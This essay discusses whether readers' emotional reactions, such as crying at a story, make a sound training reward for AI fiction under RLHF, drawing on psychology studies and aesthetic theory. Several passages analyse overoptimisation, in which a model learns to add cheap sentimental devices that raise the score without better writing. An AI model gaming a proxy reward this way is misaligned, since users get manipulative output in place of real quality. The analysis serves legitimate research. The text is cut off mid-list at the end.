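# Emotional response as a proxy for quality when training AI on human preferences

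## How human reactions become training rewards

Generative models produce text, pictures or other media on request. Developers train them on large collections of existing material and then, in part, on how people react to their output. A person might choose between two answers, press a thumbs-up button or vote for a story on a website, and the training procedure converts these reactions into a number that the model learns to increase. A program can often check whether arithmetic or computer code is correct, but it can't check creative work in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, contrasts asking which of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. The reaction therefore stands in for quality, and much of it is emotional. People disagree about whether being moved, amused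 or pleased by a piece is good enough evidence of its quality to train on.

In 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, posted a short story written by an unreleased model. The prompt, which Stefan Iversen read aloud on a podcast from Ohio State University's Project Narrative (2025), asked for metafiction (fiction about its own making) on AI and grief. In the story, a woman named Mila talks to a chatbot after losing her partner, Kai. Altman said the story had really struck him, but other readers were divided, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Suppose a model writes two stories about Kai's death, and 60 of 100 readers cry at story A but only 20 at story B. Should the developers train the model towards A?

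One view is that a model should be rewarded when its story about grief makes readers cry, because such a story is meant to move readers and tears are the most direct evidence that it has. The opposing view is that a writer can draw tears with a deathbed and a few stock phrases, whatever the merit of the writing, so the reward would teach the model to use the stock phrases. A third view is that tears should count, but only alongside other evidence, such as the judgement of people trained in writing.

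### From a choice to a score

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Lambert describes it, developers start with a model that can already follow requests. They give it a prompt and sample two or more outputs, which differ because the model picks its words partly by chance. A person reads the outputs and chooses one. The prompt, the chosen output and a rejected output make up a preference pair. The pair records only which output the person liked better, so both outputs may be poor.

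Developers fit a reward model to many such pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single score. The generator then writes new stories, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody needs to read the stories at this stage. Developers also limit how far the generator moves from its starting point, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

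Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two stories. The formula comes from giving each story a positive strength, exp(r), and setting the probability that a reader chooses A equal to A's share of the combined strength. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and A's probability of being chosen is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

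Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reader's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a reader who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a reader who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. If 73 of 100 readers choose A and the rest choose B, the gap between the scores settles very near 1.

The gap measures how consistently people choose, not how strongly they feel. If story A devastates 55 readers and leaves 45 cold enough to choose B, the fitted gap is only 0.2. If every reader slightly prefers A, the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. Some developers also ask people how strong their preference is. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that used an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to a plain choice before training. Meta added a term for preference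 strength when training its Llama 2 model, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The formula also assumes that everyone shares one underlying scale of value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the Bradley-Terry model can accommodate a noisy or unreliable judge. On that reading, the 27 readers who preferred B made errors in applying that shared scale. But they may have different taste, and the fitted score would be the same in either case.

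A preference pair does not show why a reader chose one text over the other. One reader may choose a story because it made her cry, another because its sentences are easier to follow, and another because the alternative contradicts itself. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modelled the choices of 101 annotators across five datasets containing 1,471 stories. One group, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and textual richness. The other, mainly experts, valued thematic development, rhetorical variety and how sentiment changes through the story. An ordinary preference thus mixes feeling with judgement, in proportions that vary between readers. Recorded choices are therefore only indirect evidence of feeling.

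### Ways of recording a feeling

An emotional response is what a person feels when they encounter a work. Researchers can record it more directly than by asking the person to choose between two stories. They commonly describe it by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and its arousal, which is how strong or activating it is. Anger and delight, for example, can have the same arousal but very different valence.

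Readers who cry at Kai's death are hard to place on either scale. Being moved usually combines sadness with warmer feelings such as affection or closeness. It also involves less arousal than the word "tears" suggests. *Being moved by modern abstract art* notes that bodily measurements, taken in aggregate, often put it in the middle-to-low range. A reward for pleasantness might therefore favour a cheerful story over a moving one, and a reward for arousal might favour a frightening one. Anyone who proposes to train on "emotion" needs to specify whether they mean pleasantness, arousal or being moved.

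In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner and colleagues separate explicit feedback, such as a button or slider, from implicit feedback, such as a gesture or a brain signal. A developer can use a slider value more or less directly as a reward, but needs an additional statistical model to turn a grimace into one, and that model introduces its own errors.

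The simplest method is self-report, which means asking readers how moved they were. Their answers reflect what they noticed and were willing to state, and can shift with what they believe about the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant thought a text was well written but marked it down after learning that AI had a part in it, because it then seemed to lack a soul. This effect is not consistent. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short fiction received average ratings of 4.72 when labeled "human", 4.52 when labeled "AI" and 4.37 with no label, differences small enough to be due to chance. Both studies concern evaluations of the text, which are related to reports of feeling but not the same.

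**Facial expression.** A camera records facial movements, and the feeling behind them has to be inferred. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which tested the textbook expressions for six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. The average correlation between the expected expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, and the expected expression appeared in only about 22% of emotional episodes. People also smile to appease or to show approval, as *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* points out, and social rules govern which feelings they show.

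However, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos and found that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what viewers said they felt, despite very large differences between individuals. The two results are compatible, since a single stereotyped face can be a poor sign of its emotion while many small movements together carry a fair amount of information. Human observers may agree reliably on fewer dimensions. According to *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, people in different cultures who label faces in their own words agree robustly only on valence and arousal. Researchers have nonetheless used viewers' expressions directly as a training reward.

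**Bodily signals.** *Tears Falling on Goosebumps* (Wassiliwizky, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2017) is an example of careful measurement. The researchers asked 25 students to bring film scenes that had repeatedly moved them to tears. Each student watched the scenes alone and pressed a button while feeling moved to tears, as a small camera filmed the skin of the calf for goosebumps. Electrodes on the fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal whether the feeling is positive or negative. Other electrodes measured activity in the frowning muscle, which indicates negative feeling, and the smiling muscle, which indicates positive feeling. Activity in both at once would indicate a mixed state. Arousal was highest when tears and goosebumps occurred together.

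These conditions were close to ideal because the students had picked scenes already known to affect them. When someone reads a stranger's story, many other things can influence their reaction. *Are You Awed Yet?* notes that cold also causes goosebumps, and a reader who has recently lost someone may cry at a story that doesn't make the next reader cry.

Thumbs and votes record approval, which is partly emotional. Because pressing a thumb is optional, Metz and colleagues suggest treating a press as a sign of a very positive or very negative response. On that reading, mild satisfaction goes largely unrecorded. OpenAI has used thumbs from ChatGPT users in training. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and, according to Lambert, use the person's choice in training.

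Votes bring further distortions, which Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove in *LitBench*. They built preference pairs from upvotes on a Reddit forum where members write stories to prompts. Stories posted earlier have longer to gather votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. The winning story was still the longer one in 65.25% of pairs, so they discarded pairs until length no longer favoured either side. When they read 50 pairs themselves, the winners often had a twist or surprising humour, while many of the losers "felt dry and lacked emotional qualities". Votes therefore do reflect feeling, but without this filtering, exposure and length would have influenced the pairs more.

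Lambert lists page-view time among the implicit measures that developers may adopt without asking how they interact with the setting that produced them. Time on a page measures attention at best, and it also increases when a story is long or confusing. The record is the same whether a reader stops because a death scene was too upsetting or because someone came to the door.

**Simulated users.** A language model can also play the user and report an emotional reaction. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a model for supportive conversation. The simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it generates "inner thoughts" and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

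The simulated user's score is a model's prediction of how a real person would react, and it depends on the simulator's habits and instructions as well as on the reply. Wang and colleagues call the score "verifiable" because explicit reasoning steps produce each change, and they cite strong correlations with established psychological measures. But being able to trace how a score was produced doesn't establish that it matches anyone's feelings. By default, they also used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user in both training and evaluation, so some of any improvement could be adaptation to that simulator.

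### Three claims behind the word "proxy"

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about because it is easier to observe. Calling readers' tears a proxy for a story's quality can mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that the stories that move people tend to be better. Wassiliwizky and colleagues report earlier findings that viewers regarded sad films that moved them to tears as good. Such a correlation is enough to sort existing stories, provided they resemble the ones used to measure it. It helps if different people supply the emotional response and the quality rating, since a viewer who has just cried may rate the film highly for that reason alone.

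The claim that a story's merit causes readers' tears is stronger than the claim that the two go together. They could go together without causation if, for instance, skilled writers more often choose to write about death. An experimenter could test for causation by keeping Kai's death and rewriting the prose well or badly. If readers cried equally at both versions, the death would explain most of the tears and the quality of the writing very little.

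Training depends on a third claim, that the reaction still tracks quality once a model has learned to produce it. This claim can be false even when the other two are true. Suppose that tears depend on quality plus shock, and that human writers all use about the same amount of shock. Among their stories, better writing causes more tears, so counting tears identifies the better work. But a model in training can vary the shock. If shock is easier to add than quality, the score goes up while the writing stays the same or gets worse, a failure known as overoptimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related mismatch, in which developers fit the reward to comparisons between outputs but then use it to train a system, which may behave worse than the fit would suggest. A study that only correlates tears with merit in finished human work therefore cannot show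 whether to train towards story A. Answering that question requires training a model on the reaction and then judging its stories by a measure that was not part of the reward.

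## The case that work which moves people is good work

If a story exists largely to affect its readers, then a story that makes 60 of them cry has succeeded. Dubos expressed this view in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that a work "which moves us greatly must be excellent on the whole". *What Are Aesthetic Emotions?* (Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) treats his line as an early statement of its own subject. The view can now be applied to machine-written fiction, which can move readers even though it has no author in the ordinary sense.

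### A definition that leaves out the author

*LLMs and Literature*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to a critic who thought that language models can only produce average writing and that literature requires one human mind addressing another. The essay's working definition is that good writing makes you think or feel, and really good writing does both. If a text reliably does this, the essay argues, it is odd to deny it literary value because of how it was produced.

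Someone who thinks that value requires a human author would reject that definition, so the essay compares text to a sunset. A sunset across a lake can be beautiful and move people in many ways, though nobody intended it. Even people who believe in a god don't usually think that the god arranges the details of each sunset. The essay argues that if beauty can exist in nature without intent, there is no obvious reason why text should be different.

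The argument also requires models to be capable of writing that moves people. The author reports having thought and felt things in response to poems and stories while knowing that models had written them. The critic had objected that a chatbot has no adrenaline or limbic system and isn't afraid of death. The author replies that only the reader needs glands for writing to be moving. In response to the charge that model writing is average, the author concedes that a generic prompt produces generic prose. But a request for a story about a sentient vacuum cleaner, in a mix of the styles of Thomas Pynchon, Harlan Ellison and H. P. Lovecraft, produced something much stranger.

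In the discussion under the essay, its author says the disagreement is about whether literary value lies in communication between conscious minds or in what happens to the reader. Two comments complicate the second view. One points out that a model's text, unlike a sunset, carries commitments from the model's training about what matters and what is settled, and the author agrees. Another brings up Sylvia Plath, who killed herself a month after her only novel, *The Bell Jar*, came out in the United Kingdom. Readers who know this respond partly to her life, so the book's effect on them includes their beliefs about the writer.

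The sunset example shows that a thing can have value without an author, but not that the strength of people's feelings measures how much value it has, which is what a training reward would assume. The definition also counts a story as good if it makes people think without making them cry, but a reward based only on tears would mark that story as a failure. Since the definition only separates good writing from the rest, it doesn't help a developer choose between two stories that both move people.

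### Tolstoy's measure of excellence

In *What is Art?* (1897), Leo Tolstoy described art as the transmission of feeling from artist to audience, which he called infection. He held that a work that infects nobody isn't art, however realistic or interesting it may be, and that the degree of infection is "the sole measure of excellence in art". He applied this measure apart from subject matter, and considered separately whether the transmitted feelings were good or bad.

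According to Tolstoy, a work is more infectious when the feeling in it is individual, clearly expressed and sincerely felt. He considered sincerity the most important because someone who really has a feeling will have it in their own way and will look for a clear way to express it. He also thought that audiences notice when sincerity is missing, and that a reader who senses the author is writing merely to act on him begins to resist and is repelled by even the cleverest technique.

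Tolstoy's demand for sincerity makes him awkward to cite in defence of a model trained for its emotional effect on readers. He held that a work must come from its author's inner need for expression to be art, which rules out the model's story even if it seems sincere and every reader cries. One commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that models have read so much by people with glands that they have "virtual glands" of their own. Tolstoy would probably have answered that a feeling blended from thousands of writers isn't individual.

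Tolstoy also had a particular feeling in mind, a joyful sense of union with the artist and with everyone else the work has reached. He distinguished it from the amusement and excitement people get from counterfeit art, and he believed that most people in his society could no longer tell the difference, much as a colour-blind man can't tell green from red. He would therefore not have accepted the general public's tears as a measure of good art. Someone who defends training AI on such tears can keep his idea that art works by transmitting feeling, but must give up the conditions that stopped him from praising every work that makes people cry.

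### Forms that aim at a feeling

The view is stronger for genres that aim to produce a particular reaction. A joke fails if it amuses nobody, as does a horror story that frightens nobody. Amusing people is part of what makes a joke good, rather than a proxy for some other merit. The worry that a proxy will diverge from its target is therefore weaker here, because the reaction is part of the target.

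Menninghaus and colleagues' theory of aesthetic emotions includes a similar claim about suspense. Ordinary suspense is uncertainty about what will happen. It becomes an aesthetic emotion when it also contributes to the viewer's appreciation of the story as well made and engaging. Unpleasant feelings can contribute too. The Max Planck Society's *Beautifully sad* describes a model in which art gives people enough distance to feel fear or sadness safely, and the interplay of good and bad feelings makes the experience more varied and exciting.

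Readers expect different feelings from different forms. Knoop, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the aesthetic space of literature "from below"*, gave 1,544 German-speaking students two minutes to list adjectives for the aesthetics of literature, or of one form of it. "Funny" and "sad" were the most relevant terms for plays and comedies, and "suspenseful" ranked high for novels and short stories. For poetry, students listed "romantic" and words borrowed from music, such as "rhythmic" and "melodious". These lists record expectations, so they can't show that a funnier comedy is better. But they suggest that a developer who used one emotion score for every kind of request would often reward the wrong feeling.

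The genre argument also implies that a good joke must amuse people, but not that amusing them is enough, since people laugh at bad jokes too. It is much easier to conclude that a joke failed when nobody laughed than to conclude that a joke with 60 laughs is better than one with 20.

Other kinds of writing fit the argument less well. Suppose someone asks a model for a condolence letter to Mila. The letter should comfort her, but her tears would reveal little about its quality, because she is already grieving and death moves people even without good prose. When Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Psychological Construct of Being Moved*, asked 228 students to recall a moving event, death and funerals tied with disasters as the most common type, each accounting for 24 of the 226 usable descriptions. Only Mila can report whether the letter comforted her, so an annotator comparing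 two such letters can only report which one seems more touching to a stranger.

A technical essay on why a bridge collapsed can be excellent without moving anyone, and one that gives the wrong cause is bad however much it moves people. Menninghaus and colleagues (2018) use mathematics to make this distinction, since a solution has to be correct and people may also admire its elegance. People may admire a famous equation without fully understanding it, so admiration is a poor check on whether it is right. The LessWrong definition works better than a pure appeal to feeling because it also includes writing that makes people think, although a mistaken essay can do that too.

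Reactions to a difficult novel depend partly on when readers are asked. A reader who gives up on page 40 will report boredom, and *Measuring aesthetic emotions* cites studies in which boredom, distress, fear or anger went with lower liking and aesthetic appeal. But *Parallelisms and deviations* describes a theory, the pleasure-interest model, in which demanding features can increase liking if readers manage to cope with them. There is some support for this from research on painting. In *Being moved by modern abstract art*, visitors to a Vienna exhibition tended to be more moved by paintings they felt they understood, whereas colour and composition didn't predict how moved they were. A defender of the view can therefore argue for waiting until readers have finished the novel. By then, though, many who disliked it will have stopped reading, so the remaining reactions will be too favourable.

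### What studies of being moved measured

In the best-known experiment on sad films, Hanich, Wagner and colleagues (*Why we like to watch sad films*, 2014) showed 76 people 38 film clips in a cinema. In every clip, someone learns that a person close to them has died. The films ranged from *Love Story* to *Aliens* and *The Bourne Ultimatum*. Viewers heard a short synopsis before each clip and afterwards rated how sad they had felt, how moving the clip was and what they thought of it.

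People enjoyed the clips more when they felt sadder, but Hanich and colleagues found that being moved accounted for almost all of this relationship. In their pilot study, which had 44 students and mostly seven-point scales, each extra point of sadness went with 0.27 more points of liking. It also went with 0.74 more points of being moved, and each of those points went with 0.46 more points of liking among ratings with the same level of sadness. Multiplying 0.74 by 0.46 gives about 0.34, which is close to the 0.33 estimated with a fuller model and more than the whole 0.27. The remaining effect of sadness was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, so sadness that didn't move viewers didn't make them like a clip more.

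For a training reward, it matters whether these viewers were reporting that they liked a clip or judging that it was good. The main study asked about both. One question was how much viewers liked the clip aesthetically. Another asked them to regard it as an artwork and rate how compelling its aesthetic realisation was. Hanich and colleagues report these correlations:

| Viewers' rating | Correlation with being moved | Correlation with being moved to tears |
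|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic liking | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Compelling aesthetic realisation | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Film worth seeing | 0.60 | 0.43 |

These correlations are substantial, and they can't arise merely because some clips contain a death and others don't, since every clip shows the same kind of event. They also suggest that tears are a weaker sign of perceived merit than feeling moved is. Still, a correlation of 0.57 means being moved accounts for only about a third of the variation in judged merit (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

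Even this figure may overstate the support for the view. The ratings of liking and of artistic realisation correlated at 0.86, so viewers barely separated the two. Each viewer reported their feelings and judged the clip within minutes, and no outside critic rated the clips. Just before rating artistic realisation, viewers read that critics often praise films for their power to move audiences to tears. That item asked them to judge only the clip's "tissue factor", but it may have encouraged them to connect being moved with artistic quality.

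The word "moving" is also a form of praise. Hanich and colleagues concluded that being moved involves a positive judgement about a film's power to move, so a viewer who rates a clip as moving has already said something good about it. In Menninghaus and colleagues' theory, an aesthetic emotion always includes an evaluation of the object. Contempt for the murderer in a thriller includes no evaluation of the film, so it belongs to a different category even though the film caused it. Skov and Nadal reply in *There Are No Aesthetic Emotions* that nobody has shown these emotions to be different from other kinds. Menninghaus, Schindler and colleagues answer in *Aesthetic emotions are a key factor in aesthetic evaluation* that they define aesthetic emotions by their role in evaluation. Emotions defined this way would naturally predict liking, but a developer still has to work out which of a reader's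 feelings are of this type.

Other studies mostly concern enjoyment. In *Sad Movies Don't Always Make Me Cry*, sadness predicted agreement with "I enjoyed the movie" better than agreement with a statement about the movie itself. *Liking music with and without sadness* questions whether being moved is essential. Listeners considered how much pleasure they would lose if the music no longer made them feel sad, and 83% could do this and confirmed that they enjoyed the sadness itself. In describing their feelings in their own words, listeners mentioned nostalgia but not being moved. *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems* found that readers appreciated sad poems more than joyful ones, and suggests this may be because Western poetry contains more sad poems and readers are used to them. If so, a sad subject could raise ratings even if the writing were no better.

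### Judging without an answer key

Even someone who accepts all these doubts might train on reactions because a story about grief has no correct answer to check it against. Menninghaus and colleagues, following Kant, hold that the merits of an individual work cannot be fully derived from concepts, so people rely on feeling to judge them. Any rule a developer might use instead presumably came from readers' reactions too, as "avoid clichés" would have come from readers being unmoved by clichés. By this argument, experts also judge by their reactions, which are informed by wider reading.

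Another advantage of emotional reactions is that ordinary people can supply them in large numbers. Readers who cannot explain what is wrong with a paragraph can still report that it bored them. If developers waited for an objective measure of literary merit before using such reports, they would have to train on something else in the meantime, such as correct spelling or suitable length, and those are surely further from what makes a story good.

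This argument depends on the alternatives. A developer could also ask trained readers to compare two stories and give their reasons, or ask ordinary readers what they think of a story a month later. The lack of an answer key is a reason to consider immediate tears, but not to prefer them to these slower judgements, which have no answer key either. If people asked for a story that would move them, and story A moved three times as many of them as story B, that is evidence about something they wanted.

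## The case that being moved is not a sign of merit

Critics of using readers' tears as a training signal can accept that story A made 60 readers cry and story B only 20, but they deny that this shows which story is better. These critics disagree with each other about what literature is, so a good reply to one may be useless against another.

### The poem and its results

In *The Affective Fallacy* (1949), Wimsatt and Beardsley described this fallacy as "a confusion between the poem and its results", in which a critic tries to derive a standard of judgement from a poem's psychological effects. They thought this led to relativism, and that the poem itself tended to disappear from the discussion. An earlier paper of theirs had attacked judging poems by the poet's intentions. Literariness' *Key Theories of Wimsatt and Beardsley* (2018) describes the two papers as setting out central positions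 of New Criticism, a school that looked for a poem's meaning in its words alone.

Wimsatt and Beardsley also had a practical complaint that applies closely to AI training. When readers report that a story gave them intense feelings, nobody can refute them, but a critic can't use the report either. They thought such reports were either too physiological or too vague. A developer can't learn which sentences worked from a skin conductance trace of someone reading about Kai's death, which is physiological, or from a rating of six out of seven for "moving", which is vague.

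Reader-response critics, who study what readers do with a text, argued that the affective fallacy is not a fallacy, as Lynch notes in *Affective Fallacy*. In *Beyond Aesthetics*, the philosopher Noël Carroll also defends ordinary emotions as appropriate responses to art. But a developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the charge of fallacy applies to people who define a good story as one that makes readers cry. A developer who treats tears as a proxy can agree that a story and its effects are different things, and then ask how well the effects indicate the story's quality.

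Wimsatt and Beardsley also conceded a point that helps the developer. They wrote that the more specific an account of a feeling is, the closer it comes to an account of the reasons for it, which lie in the poem, and the better it predicts how other sufficiently informed readers will respond. Suppose a reader of story A reports that she cried when Mila set out two cups, because Kai had complained about her tea in an earlier scene. Another person can check that report against the text, but a preference pair records only that she chose story A.

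### Feelings made to order

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood objected to the attempt to produce a feeling chosen in advance. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), he compared this to joinery. A joiner knows a table's specification before he starts and picks the wood and tools to suit. A writer who sets out to make people cry works the same way, so the result is craft rather than art. Collingwood called it amusement if people want the feeling for its own sake, and magic if the feeling is supposed to affect practical life, as in a political speech. An artist, he thought, starts with an emotion he can't yet identify and discovers what it is by expressing it, so he can't plan the effect beforehand. Roblin explains in *Collingwood and Adorno on the Popular Arts* (2020) that, on this view, there are established techniques for arousing emotion but none for expressing it.

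Collingwood concluded that how a poem makes you feel has nothing to do with whether it is a real work of art. He criticised people who hid a poet's name and tabulated readers' reactions without considering how experienced those readers were at judging poetry. Preference data is collected in a similar way when annotators compare two unlabelled stories.

He gave defenders of this practice a dilemma. If producing reactions is the essence of art, the artist is just "a purveyor of drugs, noxious or wholesome". If reactions are only a consequence of what a work is, we can learn no more about its nature from them than we can learn about a drug's chemical composition from its effects. The second half is weak, because a doctor who sees pinpoint pupils has good reason to suspect an opioid before anyone analyses the drug, and a developer needs only that kind of evidence.

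The distinction between art and craft is also less firm than it seems. Collingwood allowed that a work of art may amuse people without ceasing to be art. He thought that the first movement of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and the finale of Mozart's *Don Giovanni* had raised the fear found in thrillers to the level of art. If so, the presence of a familiar, marketable feeling doesn't show how good a work is. Theories that define art as expression have also largely fallen out of favour, according to Collins in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression*. And someone who asks a model for a sad story, like someone who orders a table, has said in advance what they want and may be quite happy with good craft.

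But one part of Collingwood's argument still holds despite these replies, because we can use it to predict what would happen if a model were rewarded for making readers cry. A feeling chosen in advance is always of some general kind, so the means of producing it are general too, and the writer can swap one for another. Collingwood wrote that a writer produces a typical emotion by showing the typical features of whatever causes it, making the kings very royal and the cottages "very cottagesque". By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for making readers cry would write deathbed scenes that resemble every other deathbed scene. Developers can test this by checking whether a model's stories become more alike as its reward rises.

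Collingwood thought that a reader who understands a poem expresses her own emotions in the poet's words, and that we recognise a poet by this effect. The response that matters is therefore a clearer grasp of a feeling. A reader could show this grasp by explaining what she felt, but tears alone would be poor evidence of it.

### Cheap tears

A sentimental story is meant to evoke more tenderness or sorrow than it gives readers reason to feel. Kitsch is a broader term for work assembled from stock subjects, such as the brave orphan or the faithful dog waiting at a grave, and ready-made responses to them. The objection to both is that the emotion comes mostly from what the audience already feels about the subject. Readers already have strong feelings about dying children, so a writer can move them just by mentioning one.

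Collingwood compared purveyors of "sob-stuff" to comedians with well-tried methods of getting a laugh. He also mentioned sentimental books about the sea for people who live on land, and about the countryside for people who live in towns. Presumably such books sell partly because their readers have little experience to check them against.

A model could use the same methods. If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse and the reward depends on how much readers cry, the model can raise its score by giving the keeper a dying daughter. That takes a sentence or two, whereas making the keeper interesting would take the whole story.

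However, a subject that reliably moves readers isn't a fault in itself. People write about death so often because it matters to them, and it is the subject of serious elegies as well as greeting cards. Preference pairs also remove some of the problem, since both outputs answer the same prompt. If the prompt specifies that Kai has died, both stories can use his death, so any difference in how much they move readers must come from something else. That might be better prose, but it might also be another sad event that only one story includes, because the comparison controls only for what the prompt specifies.

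Readers may also get used to easy ways of evoking emotion. Someone who has read fifty deathbed scenes this month may feel little at the next one, while someone who reads two stories a year may find it devastating. A critic who dismisses the scene as too easy could be reacting to fatigue rather than to a defect. To support the charge, the critic has to explain why the story doesn't justify the emotion it evokes. The fact that many people cried doesn't settle that question either way.

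### Whether anyone is communicating

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks literature is communication between author and reader, according to *LLMs and Literature*. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he argues that a novelist needs control over every sentence, which a short prompt can't provide. He calls art a concentrated form of intention in an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He thinks generative AI dilutes intention because people put in a little and get out a lot.

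Chiang asks people who love painting to imagine a machine that produces a profoundly moving image whenever they press a button. He doubts they could respond with rapture to every image, because knowing that another was always available would make each one seem disposable. He concludes that what moves you about a painting depends partly on your knowledge of how it came to exist and on your own life, not only on the painting's measurable properties. An enthusiast might call this prejudice, since no measurement separates the machine's pictures from those in a museum. But Chiang told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that it isn't meaningful to call something better art without the context of how it was created.

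If Chiang is right, a reader can be moved to tears by a model's story even though nobody is communicating with her, so her tears aren't evidence of communication.

Wimsatt and Beardsley would have rejected successful communication as a standard, along with whether a work moves readers to tears. *The Intentional Fallacy* (1954) holds that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard of judgement. Chiang himself told Erickson that authors can't control how people interpret their work, and that art made to allow only one interpretation is probably bad. So by successful communication he can't simply mean that readers receive the message the author had in mind.

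The button example also implies that knowing a text's source will weaken readers' feelings about it. The studies of AI labels described earlier gave inconsistent results, though none of them offered readers an endless supply of text. If knowing the source does weaken feelings, the reactions of people who know it would contain information that blind comparisons remove.

But Chiang's view gives a developer little help in choosing between stories A and B. The same model wrote both in answer to the same prompt, so the same amount of human intention lies behind each. His argument might show that neither story is literature, but that bears more on whether to use the model for fiction at all than on which story to reward.

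### Causing a feeling and meriting one

A defender of emotional response can answer much of this by counting only the feelings a story merits, meaning those it gives readers good reason to have. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have worked out this distinction between meriting a feeling and merely causing it for values such as the funny, the shameful and the fearsome. Olson (2023) explains in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* that they think a joke is funny only if amusement is a fitting response to it, not merely because it elicits amusement.

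In his interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gives the example of laughing at your boss's joke at a party and realising afterwards that it was weak. Your amusement may have been sincere, and it pleased your boss, but the joke didn't merit it. D'Arms also describes a teenager who has concluded that there is nothing shameful about being gay but still feels ashamed, because his family and society condemn it. The teenager's conclusion is about what deserves shame, so neither his own feelings nor his neighbours' can refute it. D'Arms therefore thinks that such questions can't be "settled by a survey", and a set of recorded preferences is a kind of survey.

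Fittingness also differs from moral approval. If someone makes a cutting joke about your friend, loyalty may give you a reason not to be amused, but it doesn't make the joke less funny. Thinking that it does is what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy. Annotators who mark down a cruel joke in an overall score may be combining judgements of its cruelty and its funniness. A developer may have good reason to discourage cruel jokes, but should ask annotators about the two separately.

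Carroll's work helps to explain how a story can supply reasons for a feeling. He calls this criterial prefocusing, after the conditions an emotion places on its object, as fear requires something threatening. In *Beyond the Hero*, he describes how filmmakers arrange scenes, characters and music to bring about particular emotions. His *Movies, Narrative and Emotion* connects this to the protagonist's goals, which raise the questions the film later answers. A viewer who knows what a character wants has a reason to fear for her when something threatens it. But propaganda filmmakers can arrange their material just as carefully, so someone still has to judge whether the reasons a film offers are good.

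Merit is a better target than mere effect, but nobody has a way to measure it. D'Arms's discussion of danger in Scarantino's interview suggests why it would be difficult for a developer to replace readers with a checklist of these conditions. You can choke on a cherry, but people don't call cherries dangerous. To count as dangerous, a harm has to be bad enough and likely enough, and D'Arms argues that we can't set those thresholds without considering what is worth fearing. The checklist would therefore rely on the judgement it was supposed to replace. Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson don't make clear how anyone reaches justified conclusions about what is fitting.

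### Two stories about a dying child

Suppose a model writes two stories about a father whose nine-year-old daughter is dying. In the first, he is careful with money and scolds her over a library fine. Later, in hospital, she reminds him that her book is due on Thursday. She dies on Wednesday, and on Thursday he goes to the library and renews the book.

In the second story, the daughter has golden hair and never complains. It is Christmas Eve, and snow is falling. She tells her father not to cry because she will be a star, and then she dies. The narrator adds that it was the most heartbreaking night of his life. Collingwood warned that naming an emotion this way describes it instead of expressing it.

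A child's death merits grief in both stories, so the difference must be in what each story adds to the death. The first gives readers reasons to grieve for these two people in particular. The renewal matters because of the scolding, and it shows a man who can't yet finish an errand for his daughter. The child in the second story could be almost any child, and readers' grief comes from what they already feel about dying children and Christmas.

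Now suppose that 60 of 100 readers cry at each story, with the same average ratings and the same rise in skin conductance. Any score calculated from these measurements alone will be the same for both stories, and recruiting 10,000 readers would only establish the tie more precisely. If readers choose whichever story upset them more, they will split about evenly, and the best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry model will be about zero. The reward model processes the words of both stories, but these comparisons don't train it to score them differently. If extra snow leads five more readers to choose the second story, so that 55 of 100 do, the reward will favour the worse story.

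An experimenter could learn more by editing the stories. Without the scolding scene, the renewed library book should make fewer readers cry. Removing Christmas Eve from the second story might also reduce the tears. The edits would show which parts caused the feeling, but a person would still have to judge that the scolding is a good reason for it and Christmas Eve is not.

### What the evidence could settle

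The example shows that tears and merit can come apart, but not how often they do. If stories that earn their effect usually move more people as well, a developer could tolerate some mistakes. The disagreement about training therefore depends on several questions of fact:

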